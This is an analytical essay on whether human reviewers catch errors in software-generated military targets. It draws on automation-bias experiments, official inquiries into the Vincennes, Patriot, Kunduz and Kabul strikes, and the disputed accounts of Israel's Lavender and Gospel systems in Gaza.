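If reviewers catch most errors, a commander's approval provides real protection, and replacing it with supervision would let more wrong strikes through. If they catch few, that would weaken the Pentagon's position, but it wouldn't settle the disagreement between its critics and the supporters of supervision. Critics would blame a lack of time and evidence, while supporters of supervision would say that no army can provide enough of either in a fast war. To tell who is right, we need to know how reviewers perform under good conditions as well as bad ones.

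We also need to know how well people identify targets unaided. A supervised system that gets one target in 50 wrong looks dangerous compared with a perfect analyst, but rather good if analysts typically get one in ten wrong. The comparison also depends on the number of targets, because a reviewer who would examine 20 carefully may only skim 200.

Wrong data could defeat all three approaches. If an outdated register lists a school as a barracks, a commander may approve the strike, a careful reviewer may find that the file supports it, and a system operating within its preset limits may attack. The Pentagon's view also relies on commanders expecting to answer for their mistakes, and the tracing condition requires someone who understands that others can hold them responsible. If investigators rarely identify the person responsible for a mistaken strike, or that person faces no consequences,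 both views lose much of their support.

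## Experiments on whether people catch a system's errors

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on how people handle unreliable advice. Participants carried out a simulated drone mission in which a robot adviser agreed or disagreed with them at random.

Participants saw eight greyscale images, one after another, in about five seconds. Four carried a symbol for enemy fighters and four a symbol for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. They heard whether the robot agreed, answered again and chose whether to fire a missile. The robot had said when it introduced itself that it could make mistakes. Participants never learned whether they or the robot had been right, but the experimenters reminded them that a mistake could kill children.

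In the first experiment, with 135 people at a university, participants reversed their identification in 58.3% of the cases where the robot disagreed. Their accuracy in those cases fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. In the second, with 423 people online, participants reversed their identification in 67.3% of such cases, and accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. They changed their decisions about firing roughly as often. When the robot agreed, nearly everyone kept their answer, so accuracy across all trials in the first experiment fell by only about nine percentage points.

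The figures from the first experiment also allow a rough estimate of the catch rate. When the robot contradicted a right answer, participants gave that answer up about 53% of the time. When it contradicted a wrong answer, they gave it up about 72% of the time, so they had some ability to tell good advice from bad. But in 28% of trials they had made a mistake before hearing from the robot, and if the robot then endorsed the mistake, almost nobody corrected it. Counting those cases too, participants rejected about 34% of the robot's wrong verdicts and 9% of its correct ones. This is better than rubber-stamping, but two thirds of the errors got through. (The averages for the second experiment don't support the same calculation. They would imply that people gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones, and the paper's own statistical model found the opposite.)

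Participants mostly changed their decisions when they were unsure. In the first experiment, those who reversed after a disagreement had rated their confidence at about 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who did not reverse. People who thought the robot more intelligent also reversed more often. The robot's appearance mattered little. In the second experiment, participants reversed in 65.1% of disagreements with an inert machine that showed its verdict in a text box, and in 67.9% of disagreements with a talking humanoid.

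Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust. A partner that disagrees half the time and has admitted it can be wrong ought to raise suspicion, even though someone with a poor memory of the image could reasonably give some weight to a second opinion.

### Training and knowledge of AI

Some people reject a machine's advice even when it is better than their own judgement, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, expected to find it mainly among people who know nothing about AI. They expected people who know a little to trust AI too much, and people who know a lot to trust it about as much as it deserves.

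In one experiment, 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or an enemy's. They had seven or ten seconds and an image that hid some of the identifying features. They then received advice said to come from a human analyst or an AI system, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer.

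The results roughly followed the predicted curve. People with the least background in AI switched their answer 20% of the time after advice from the AI. The rate rose to 25% for people with a moderate background and fell to 16% for those with the most. But the last figure comes from few people, since about three quarters of participants scored below 0.31 on an index where the highest score was 0.86.

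Switching is also an ambiguous measure, because someone who rarely switches may be resisting bad advice or ignoring good advice. In a further analysis of people who had done badly in practice rounds, the share of switches that corrected a mistake instead of creating one rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. Knowledge of AI may therefore help people judge when to follow its advice.

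Even so, participants averaged 2.65 right answers out of five in practice, barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing does no worse on average by taking advice that is right half the time. So we learn little from this experiment about reviewers who can see that the advice is wrong.

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier experiment who had attended university and were 25 or younger. The comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer in 8.3% of rounds and the public in 18.2%, according to a model that adjusts for differences such as age and practice scores. (The paper also gives lower figures,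 3.9% and 9.0%, but these appear to count rounds in which the AI was right as well.)

The cadets caught fewer than 92% of the errors, because the count of switches leaves out cadets who had already made the same mistake as the AI. In practice rounds the cadets were right 77% of the time. If their first answers in the later rounds were equally accurate, 23% shared the AI's mistake from the start and another 8% adopted it, so the cadets caught about 69% of the errors. The same calculation gives about 34% for the public, who were right 52% of the time in practice. The true rates were probably lower, because the practice rounds had clear images and no time limit.

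No reviewer can catch the software's errors at a rate much higher than her own accuracy without it, unless a recommendation prompts her to look harder or to find evidence she wouldn't otherwise have used. If she would have mistaken the tax office for a command post herself, software that makes the same mistake only confirms her view.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' education made them more careful, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets knew more about AI, but in the statistical model only attending West Point predicted who would follow wrong advice, while background in AI and trust in it did not. The difference could be due to military training, the academy's selection of students, or the three additional years of public experience with AI between the public's participation in 2022 and the cadets' in 2025.

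The adviser's credentials also influenced the cadets more than the public. Cadets switched in 8.5% of rounds when the experimenters described the adviser, human or AI, as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they described it as still in training. The public switched about equally often in both cases. Trusting a well-tested adviser more is sensible, but it didn't help the cadets here because the experimenters had made the advice equally unreliable under both descriptions. A military analyst who relies on a supplier's inaccurate account of its testing has the same problem.

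The study reports similar rates of algorithm aversion, with cadets rejecting correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%, but these figures probably don't measure aversion. If the AI was right in about half the rounds, they would mean that people rejected nine in ten of its correct recommendations. More likely, they include everyone who already had the right answer and kept it. So we can't tell from them whether the cadets, who resisted bad advice more than the public did, also ignored more good advice as a result.

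### Advice on a moral choice

Judgements about excessive civilian harm have no correct answer to score, so researchers can only test whether advice changes them. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, tested this with 62 US military cadets who had worked with an adviser in a simulated command centre for three months. The adviser was a humanoid robot for 41 of the cadets and a person for the other 21.

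The cadets then considered an imaginary war and chose among five ways of dividing the deaths between soldiers and civilians. Saving all the civilians would kill about six million soldiers, and saving all the soldiers would kill about four million civilians. After the cadets first chose, the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. The advice changed the choices of 48.8% of cadets with a robot adviser and 47.6% of those with a human one. The groups were small enough that the study could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points.

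The adviser then recommended minimising civilian deaths. Of the 30 cadets who had changed their choice after the first recommendation, 28 changed it again, and 16 returned to their original choice. About a third of all the cadets finished more protective of civilians than they started, and only one finished less protective.

Some cadets said in written comments that they distrusted the robot. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." But as a group, they followed its advice as readily as others followed a person's. If a commander asks his staff whether they are sceptical of the software, their answers may therefore be a poor guide to how they use it.

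Because neither recommendation was right or wrong, the study can't show whether the cadets would catch a bad one. It also had no group that answered twice without advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds only because they thought again. But cadets changed their answers in both directions, which suggests that the way software frames a choice, by total deaths or by civilian deaths, can affect how much civilian harm an officer accepts.

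### Errors that outlast the software

*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) found that people may repeat a system's errors even after they stop using it. An analyst who has used targeting software may therefore not give an army an independent opinion when asked to check some targets without it.

Participants looked at images of imaginary tissue samples made of dark and light cells and judged whether each sample had a disease. The answer depended only on which colour was more common. Some participants also saw labels from a fictitious AI, which was right about every mixture except 40% dark and 60% light, which it always got wrong. In the first two experiments, this made it wrong on 10 of 60 samples. People could see the error by looking at the image, and those without the AI misclassified only about 6% of the 40/60 samples.

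In the first experiment, with 169 psychology students, those who saw the AI's labels got about a fifth of the misleading samples wrong. In the second, with 199 people online, those who saw the labels got 35% wrong. After the experimenters removed the AI, people who had used it still misclassified 18% of the misleading samples, compared with 5% in the group that had never had it. Those who had used the AI also tended to apply its mistaken rule to new samples that were half dark and half light.

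A third experiment, with 197 people, produced a stronger effect. Participants who began with the AI repeated the AI's error in 37% of cases, and still made it in 33% after the AI was removed. Practising without the AI first did not protect the other participants, who made the error in 7% of cases on their own and 37% once they had the AI.

Many people followed the AI despite knowing that it made mistakes. In the third experiment, 81% said they had noticed some. A reviewer can evidently know that software is sometimes wrong without knowing which recommendation to doubt, even when the evidence is in front of her.

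Participants had learned the rule only minutes earlier, so they may have taken the AI's labels as a correction to it. An analyst with ten years' experience of military headquarters would presumably be harder to mislead. The final phase also came straight after the first, so it is unclear how long the habit lasts. Still, if analysts learn what a command post looks like partly from the software, their later judgements will not be fully independent of it.

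### When a reviewer improves on the software

The broadest evidence comes from outside the military. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the human-AI combinations, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

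On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The combination beat both when people were more accurate than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

In one of the experiments, for example, an AI that spotted fake hotel reviews was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with its advice 69%. In the same experiment's bird classification task, the AI was also right 73% of the time, people alone 81%, and people with its advice 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine.

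This partly supports the officials who want to compare staff with and without software, since the AI usually helped. It also supports those who would replace approval with supervision, but only for tasks that software does better than the reviewers. The results varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular targeting system.

Most of these experiments also scored overall performance, which can hide the benefit of a cautious reviewer. Suppose software recommends 1,000 strikes, 50 of them on the wrong targets, and a reviewer rejects 40 of the wrong strikes and 95 of the correct ones. If both kinds of mistake count equally, accuracy falls from 95% to 89.5% and the reviewer appears to do harm, even though the army would strike 10 wrong targets instead of 50. Whether that is worth 95 missed or delayed strikes depends on the targets, but few people would consider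 a delayed strike as bad as a wrongful one.

### Experts doing their own work

Professional reviewers may do better than the volunteers in most experiments. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, examined why studies of automation bias disagree. Of the studies they collected, nine found the bias and four did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they had no stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two used experts on work unlike their own. In the other two, experts did a realistic version of their own job, and the evidence for bias was much weaker. All four studies that found no bias also used experts on their own kind of task.

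Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that people check advice less carefully when they have no reason to care about the result. Online workers earn more by finishing quickly. The explanation is plausible, but there are few studies, and they differed in other ways too. In many of those that found bias, participants had to predict the future, which is harder than judging what is already there.

In their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found that experts as well as beginners become complacent and stop monitoring automation closely, especially when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice does not solve the problem. Vaccaro and colleagues also found no significant difference in results between types of participant, although they measured how well people and AI performed together rather than automation bias.

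These findings are compatible if expertise helps mainly when the expert has attention to spare. An analyst who knows the town and has an hour for one building may catch an error that a student would miss. The same analyst may do little better than the student while also watching a drone feed, answering messages and working through a queue.

### Missing warnings and rejected advice

Nearly all these experiments test for errors of commission, in which a person accepts bad advice. A person can also make an error of omission by failing to act because the software raised no alert. Kahn and colleagues could not test for errors of omission, because participants could change their answers only if they received advice.

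Omission errors matter for the automated checks that some targeting experts want, in which software would warn staff that a proposed target might be a school. Suppose staff searching by hand find 60% of the schools wrongly included on a target list, and a new tool finds 50%. If the two searches are independent, together they find 80%. But if staff take the absence of a warning as proof that a building is safe to strike, they stop searching, and only the tool's 50% are found, which is fewer than staff found without it.

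There is some evidence that people miss what a system fails to flag. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people searching images or text can tire and look only at what the AI has highlighted. Parasuraman and Manzey found that imperfect decision aids lead to both omission and commission errors. The experiments on tissue samples come close to testing omission. Vicente and Matute swapped the meaning of the colours for half the participants, so some of them saw an AI label diseased samples as healthy. But those participants still received advice, and a missing alert may be easier to overlook than a wrong label.

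People can also fail by rejecting good advice, and the consequences depend on what the advice was. Rejecting a correct recommendation to strike means a lost or delayed opportunity, while rejecting a correct identification of something as civilian can kill people. Kahn and colleagues cite the US warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

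The drone simulation is modestly reassuring on this point. Holbrook and colleagues found that people who had first identified a target as civilian were less likely to change their minds than those who had first identified it as an enemy. The researchers interpret this as reluctance to kill, even in a simulation. If real reviewers behave similarly, they will resist a mistaken recommendation to strike more than a mistaken one to hold fire.

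### How far the results apply to strikes

No participant in the threat-identification experiments reviewed a real target. Kahn and colleagues describe their work as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and call for similar tests on non-commissioned officers and officers later in their careers. Cadets have not yet spent years reading intelligence reports, advising on the law or commanding troops. Fewer than half of those invited took part, and those who did may have been more conscientious than those who did not.

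Low stakes could bias the results in either direction. Someone who knows that a mistake could kill a family may check more carefully than a student earning course credit. But she may also accept advice more readily, for fear that a rocket launcher will fire while she hesitates or that her commander will blame her for the delay. The participants could reject any advice without consequences. Kahn and colleagues point out that an army could also instruct its staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants. The staff's errors would then come from following orders, and a test of individual bias would not reveal the cause.

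The evidence available to reviewers differs too. In the drone simulation, the symbol had vanished, so participants could check the robot's advice only against their memory. Targeting staff can often reopen the reports or ask for a new image. But participants in that simulation and in the aircraft experiments gave their own answer before they received any advice. A reviewer who opens a target folder already knows what the software recommends, and Ziadeh and Knoche report that people rely more on a recommendation when they see it before forming their own view.

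The experiments also tested people one at a time, whereas several people review a real target. Four reviewers might catch an error that one would miss, or each might check less carefully because the other three are checking. We therefore can't work out how well the whole process performs from one person's catch rate.

The biggest difference is probably how often the advice was wrong. It was wrong about half the time in the threat-identification experiments and 17% to 25% of the time in the tissue-sample experiments. No competent army would knowingly use targeting software that was wrong half the time. Experimenters have a practical reason to use such high rates. If only 1% of the advice were wrong, they would need 10,000 trials to observe 100 responses to wrong advice. But people may behave differently when errors are rare. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited by Kahn and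 colleagues, concluded that people make more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with those whose accuracy varies.

Reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors as the software improves. Suppose software recommends 1,000 strikes, 10% of them are wrong, and reviewers catch 80% of the errors. They prevent 80 wrong strikes and let 20 through. If better software gets only 1% wrong, but reviewers have come to trust it and catch only 20% of its errors, they prevent two wrong strikes and let eight through. Civilians are safer with the better software, even though the reviewers now contribute little. An army that counted only wrong strikes would see fewer of them and might wrongly conclude that its reviewers had improved.

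## What human review missed before AI-generated targets

The experiments mostly tested one volunteer at a time, and no real target was at stake. Official inquiries into four American attacks describe how whole teams checked a target in a real conflict and didn't notice they had misidentified it. Automated air defences supplied the data in two cases. In the other two, people identified the target without advice from an algorithm.

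### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force shared with civilian airlines. The Airbus was bound for Dubai with about 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked it by radar and recorded a steady climb, but the crew told their captain, Will Rogers, that it was an F-14 fighter descending towards them. He shot it down about seven minutes after take-off.

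Fogarty (1988), in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight*, traced the mistaken identification of the airliner as a fighter to a signal attributed to the wrong aircraft. An operator had selected the airliner on his screen but left the equipment that reads identification codes pointing at the airport for almost 90 seconds. The equipment picked up a code that Iranian F-14s had used, possibly from a military aircraft on the ground. The airliner never sent that code. Any aircraft can use the code it did send, so that code didn't prove the airliner was civilian. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial flight, but nobody else questioned the identification.

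The reported descent is harder to explain. When the aircraft was less than 15 miles away, the sailor who relayed tactical information began reporting that it was losing height, although the display at his own station would have shown it climbing. Fogarty suggested that he might have mistaken the falling range for the altitude, or that stress had led him to fit the data to the attack he expected. Three other people believed the aircraft was descending. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review of the inquiry that it was unclear whether they had reached that view independently.

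The officer who advised Rogers on air threats could have corrected the report by checking the aircraft's altitude on the console in front of him. Instead, he passed on what his colleagues told him because, he testified, he had no reason to doubt them. Rogers was directing the gun battle and had less than four minutes between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. The large displays he was watching couldn't show its altitude.

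Rogers also asked the admiral commanding the task force to agree to the shot. The admiral agreed, provided the ship warned the aircraft first, but he had no usable live data link and couldn't verify what the Vincennes told him. The crew then treated the pilot's failure to answer their radio warnings as a sign of hostility. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy with take-off and air traffic control to monitor the distress frequency.

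Fogarty concluded that nobody had been negligent and that Rogers had acted prudently on what he knew. He added that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's system. The senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. He censured the air-warfare officer for not checking it, but the defense secretary had the censure withdrawn. Crowe thought the report was unlikely to have been decisive, because the aircraft was approaching during a battle, did not reply and was low enough to attack even while climbing.

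Kahn and colleagues say the ship's system correctly identified the airliner as civilian, but Crowe wrote that Aegis couldn't identify types of aircraft and that people had to do that. The system did supply the correct altitude, which contradicted one part of the crew's story. The inquiry didn't establish that anyone had read that altitude and rejected it, so although the crew acted against correct data, the case isn't a clear example of algorithm aversion.

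The mistake also persisted after the attack. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe first told the public that the plane was diving and outside its usual air corridor. Investigators could correct this because Aegis had recorded its data and the crew's actions at their consoles. Without those recordings, an inquiry would have depended largely on witnesses who sincerely remembered a descent.

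### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The batteries were there to intercept ballistic missiles but could also defend themselves against missiles that home in on radar. The system classified the Tornado, which was returning to its base in Kuwait, as one of these missiles, and the crew accepted the classification and fired.

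According to The Register (2004), a British defence minister's report linked the shooting of the Tornado to a failure of the aircraft's identification equipment. The report also cited the American troops' inexperience, their heavy reliance on technology and their lack of equipment that could have helped them recognise the aircraft as friendly.

Commanders then told the batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that any further launch would get a second check. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this safeguard failed. Interference led the system to report a ballistic missile that didn't exist. A battalion officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode and one of them fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the missile and found the F/A-18 instead. The officer either didn't know about the automatic mode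 or forgot it under pressure.

In this second shooting, a person had to act before the system could fire, but he didn't realise that his order would launch a missile. The crew therefore hadn't simply approved a bad recommendation.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that the electronic signals meant to identify friendly aircraft had performed very poorly, as they had in many exercises. Patriot missile batteries also received little information from other air defence systems, so a crew unsure what it was tracking had few ways to check. Patriot ran largely automatically, and the Army had trained operators to trust its software. This suited a heavy missile attack, but friendly flights over Iraq outnumbered the enemy missiles that Patriot engaged by more than 4,000 to one. The board recommended giving operators more control.

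John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, studied the shootings at the request of the general in charge of air defence training. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), he found that the Army already had evidence from operational tests of the system misclassifying what it tracked, but that this information never reached operators' training. Instructors concentrated on rote drills, and units often put inexperienced people in key positions. Crews learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system without question.

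These crews therefore did not understand how the system fails, which is one of the critics' five conditions. Although they could refuse to fire, they had little idea when to do so. Hawley later wrote that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is, in effect, fully automated. He said he had warned the Army about such problems in an unpublished 1992 paper.

After the second shooting, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation. They launched no more missiles during the invasion. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for this procedure to work, so the new rule might have stopped necessary launches as well as mistaken ones. No more ballistic missiles came, so the rule was never tested against one.

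The Army later taught operators how to question the system's classifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests, particularly when crews faced situations they hadn't explicitly trained for.

### The Kunduz hospital, 2015

Shortly after 2 a.m. on 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship began firing on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. Its crew thought they were attacking a Taliban-held building about 400 metres away. Doctors Without Borders (2016), the charity that ran the hospital, put the death toll at 42, including 14 of its staff.

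Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) had given US officials the correct coordinates of its Kunduz hospital, and the military had entered them on its no-strike list. But the aircrew didn't have ready access to the list, according to CENTCOM's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*. *'Fog of War' Led to Deadly Kunduz Hospital Strike* (2016) reports that the aircraft took off 69 minutes early for an urgent mission, before the crew had prepared adequately. A communications system then failed on the way, so the crew couldn't receive updates.

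The aircraft's equipment first directed the crew to an empty field, according to PBS's *Human error led to U.S. forces striking Afghan hospital*. They looked instead for a building that matched a verbal description of the target, and chose the hospital. When the aircraft returned to its original orbit, the equipment pointed to the correct building, but the crew stuck to the description, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Human Error Mostly to Blame for Deadly Hospital Attack*. They had some reason to distrust equipment that had just sent them to a field, but nobody resolved the discrepancy between the two locations before they fired.

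The officer directing the attack from the ground relied mainly on Afghan partners and couldn't distinguish the hospital from the intended target. The investigation also found that he lacked the authority to direct the attack in those circumstances.

The best remaining chance to prevent the attack came a minute before it began, when the crew sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters at Bagram. General John Campbell, the US commander in Afghanistan, said in remarks quoted by The Washington Times (2015) that the headquarters had the no-strike list but didn't notice that the coordinates were on it. Checking them against the list required no judgement about the building's use or the value of the target, and software could have done it almost instantly.

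Hospital staff and their colleagues started alerting US officials about 11 minutes into the attack. Another 19 minutes passed before the message reached the ground commander and he stopped the attack. If armies replace approval with supervision, they will depend on such warnings reaching someone who can stop an attack.

Campbell (2015) acknowledged in *Statement on the Kunduz MSF Hospital Investigation* that US forces had failed to meet their own standards. CENTCOM (2016) reports that the inquiry blamed human errors, made worse by failures of procedure and equipment. Campbell concluded that some personnel had broken the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement, but the inquiry didn't call the attack a war crime because nobody had known the building was a hospital. The military has since loaded the no-strike list onto aircraft before take-off, so that crews depend less on messages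 during a flight.

### The Kabul drone strike, 2021

In August 2021, as US forces were leaving Afghanistan, a suicide bomber killed nearly 200 people outside Kabul's airport, according to Lawfare. US forces expected another attack, and intelligence suggested it might involve a white Toyota Corolla, a very common car in the city. On 29 August they followed one by drone for about eight hours. Analysts watched the driver make several stops and load containers into the car, and concluded that he was preparing a bombing.

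The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation, and the containers held water. The strike killed him and nine other people, seven of them children. The video had accurately shown what he did, but the analysts were wrong about why he did it.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, found no violation of the law. He blamed errors in carrying out the strike, communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes. An independent check on the driver or the office he visited might have exposed the mistake, and Said suggested that a separate team argue against the prevailing interpretation. The video also showed a child near the target about two minutes before the launch, which Said described as easy to miss.

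Some invented figures show how much confirmation bias can distort a judgement. Suppose one suspicious car in 100 carries a bomb, and analysts see five separate actions, each 90% as likely from an innocent driver as from a bomber. Together, these actions should raise the probability of a bomb from 1% to only about 1.7%. If the analysts treat each action as twice as likely from a bomber, they will put the probability at about 24%, even though nothing they saw clearly distinguished a bomber from an aid worker.

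The Kabul analysts had far longer to study their target than the 20 seconds that reviewers in Gaza reportedly spent on some of theirs. But in the extra time, they mostly saw more ordinary behaviour and misinterpreted it. More time helps reviewers when they use it to look for evidence that could prove them wrong.

### What the cases have in common

The Vincennes crew relied too little on their equipment, and the crew that shot down the Tornado relied too much on theirs. A general instruction to trust or distrust the machine would therefore have helped in one case and made the other worse. At Kunduz, the aircrew's equipment was wrong at first and right later, so no fixed level of trust would have worked even for a single flight.

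More specific checks might have helped. The air-warfare officer could have read the altitude on his console, and staff at Bagram could have searched the no-strike list for the coordinates. The Patriot crew had less to check against, because their battery had poor connections to other sources of information. More time or a second approver might not have helped them much if everyone still had only the same mistaken classification to look at.

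Counting the people involved also exaggerates how much checking took place. Four people on the Vincennes believed the aircraft was descending, and an admiral agreed to the decision to fire, but most of them may have been repeating one sailor's report.

The Vincennes and Patriot crews were responding to apparent threats, the Kunduz crew were supporting troops on the ground, and the military described the Kabul strike as self-defence. None of these attacks was an ordinary planned strike in which staff reviewed a building from a target list over several days, so they reveal more about dynamic targeting and air defence than about the review of a building like the supposed command post. They also can't show whether modern decision-support systems would have made these teams more accurate. Kunduz and Kabul do support the argument that people misidentify targets without algorithmic advice, as do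 other mistakes described by CNA (2018), such as soldiers taking girls with sickles for armed men.

### Why they give no error rate

Investigators chose these cases because something had gone badly wrong and the victims were hard to overlook. The victims included airline passengers, allied airmen, an international charity's patients and a family traced by journalists. Other mistakes take longer to emerge. A US strike killed dozens of civilians in Baghuz, Syria, in March 2019, but The New York Times did not report on it until November 2021.

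The Patriot record comes closest to providing a rate. Two of the 11 American Patriot engagements (18%) hit friendly aircraft. Friendly aircraft made 41,000 flights, so about one flight in 20,000 was hit. Neither figure shows what share of false threats crews caught, because that depends on how many they faced. If they had faced 20, they would have caught 90%, but if they had faced only the two that led to the shootings, they would have caught none. Hawley mentions "close calls" in the 1991 Gulf War, but only as anecdotes.

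The public probably knows about some examples of restraint in the Persian Gulf only because the inquiry into the Vincennes shooting described the events that led up to it. Rogers held his fire when the airliner reached 20 miles, the distance at which he had said he would shoot. The day before, another US ship warned away a potentially threatening Iranian F-14. In June a third ship repeatedly challenged a British Airways flight, which turned as instructed and nearly collided with another civilian aircraft.

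Armed forces seldom publish information about the strikes that review stopped. Describing a rejected target could reveal what they know about an enemy, and there are no casualties to prompt outsiders to demand an investigation. Staff may not record a refusal as a refusal. An analyst can drop a doubtful nomination before opening a folder on it, and a lawyer can keep asking for more evidence until the opportunity passes.

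Figures on targets that lawyers or commanders rejected would help only if they included the reasons. A commander may refuse a correctly identified target because the strike would kill too many civilians, or because he wants to keep listening to the people inside. Such refusals can be good decisions, but they don't show that reviewers catch misidentified targets. A lawyer may also persuade a commander to use a smaller bomb before he approves a strike, in which case the review might have saved lives even though nobody rejected the target.

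The recommendations approved after Kunduz called for a review after every strike on a building, planned or defensive (*Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres*, Hickman, 2016). Such reviews could uncover mistakes that nobody had reported. But they would cover only strikes that went ahead, so they still couldn't show how many errors reviewers had caught beforehand.

Some wrongful strikes may also have had no proper review. Lawfare called it especially disturbing that US forces had routinely bypassed the targeting process in the air war against the Islamic State. Counting those strikes as errors that reviewers missed would make review look less effective than it is, but leaving them out would hide how often forces avoided it.

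## Reviewing targets at high volume in Gaza and Somalia

Six Israeli intelligence officers gave the fullest public account of people reviewing software-generated targets in bulk. They spoke anonymously to +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, which published their claims in *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) in April, six months into the war in Gaza. They said the army listed tens of thousands of people as possible targets and checked many of the names for only a few seconds. Israel's military disputes much of this.

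### What the officers described

Lavender reportedly scored almost everyone in Gaza by how many characteristics they shared with militants. Fortune (2024) reports that the list of potential targets reached as many as 37,000 people at one point. The dataset included some civil defence workers. If engineers had labelled them as militants, the software could have learned to treat ordinary features of rescue work as signs that someone was a militant.

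People decided how long the list would be. In *Expedient or Reckless*, Elliott relays the officers' claim that Unit 8200, the army's cyber-intelligence organisation, chose the characteristics and widened the search in the first weeks of the war. The 37,000 names came from this wider search.

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposed buildings as targets. The Conversation cites an earlier +972 report that Gospel generated targets "almost automatically". Elliott suggests that it collects reports about a militant and proposes any address that recurs in them, which would often be his family's home. A third program, Where's Daddy?, reportedly alerted the military when someone on Lavender's list went home. A wrong score for one person could therefore lead to a strike on a house full of people who were not on any list.

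According to Longreads, the army didn't require officers to find out why Lavender had chosen someone or to look at the raw intelligence. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the person was a man. *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike* (Airwars, 2026) quotes the officer, who recalled handling dozens of names a day with "zero added-value as a human". Sources told +972 that the checks were short because the list was so long and most people on it were considered so unimportant.

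They also said the army knew from a sample that Lavender was only about 90% accurate. On a list of 37,000 names, a 10% error rate would mean 3,700 people wrongly listed. If 95% of those were men, a flawless check of each person's sex would remove 185 women and leave 3,515 men. These figures are illustrations, not counts of victims, because nobody has shown how many of the 37,000 the army attacked.

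The 10% error rate is uncertain. If staff had sampled 300 names and found 30 errors, the true rate could plausibly be from 7% to 13%, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people. Staff would also have needed a reliable way to tell who was a militant. If they relied on the same phone records and informants as the software, they would have missed some of its errors.

### What Israel's military says

The Israeli military insisted that analysts examine each target independently. It also told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and did not list confirmed operatives whom forces could attack. Nover notes in *Israel's lethal AI* that the military did not deny Lavender's existence.

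According to Elliott's summary, two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, say the army uses such tools only at a very preliminary stage. Lawyers and more senior intelligence officers then study the recommendations in a "target room". Mimran says these reviewers sometimes reject recommendations. If this account is right, the 20 seconds may have been only one check among several. But occasional rejections don't by themselves show that the later checks caught errors.

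Both sides agree that software linked intelligence about large numbers of people and that a person approved each target. Israel doesn't appear to deny using technology to produce targets on a large scale, and Elliott notes that it hasn't explicitly denied the 20-second checks either. They disagree about what else staff did between the software's score and the strike.

Elliott argues that the accounts differ because Israel describes how the process is supposed to work, while the officers describe what staff did under pressure in the first weeks. This is plausible, but it assumes the officers are right about what staff did, which is the point in dispute. They may have known only their own part of the process and not what happened in the target room.

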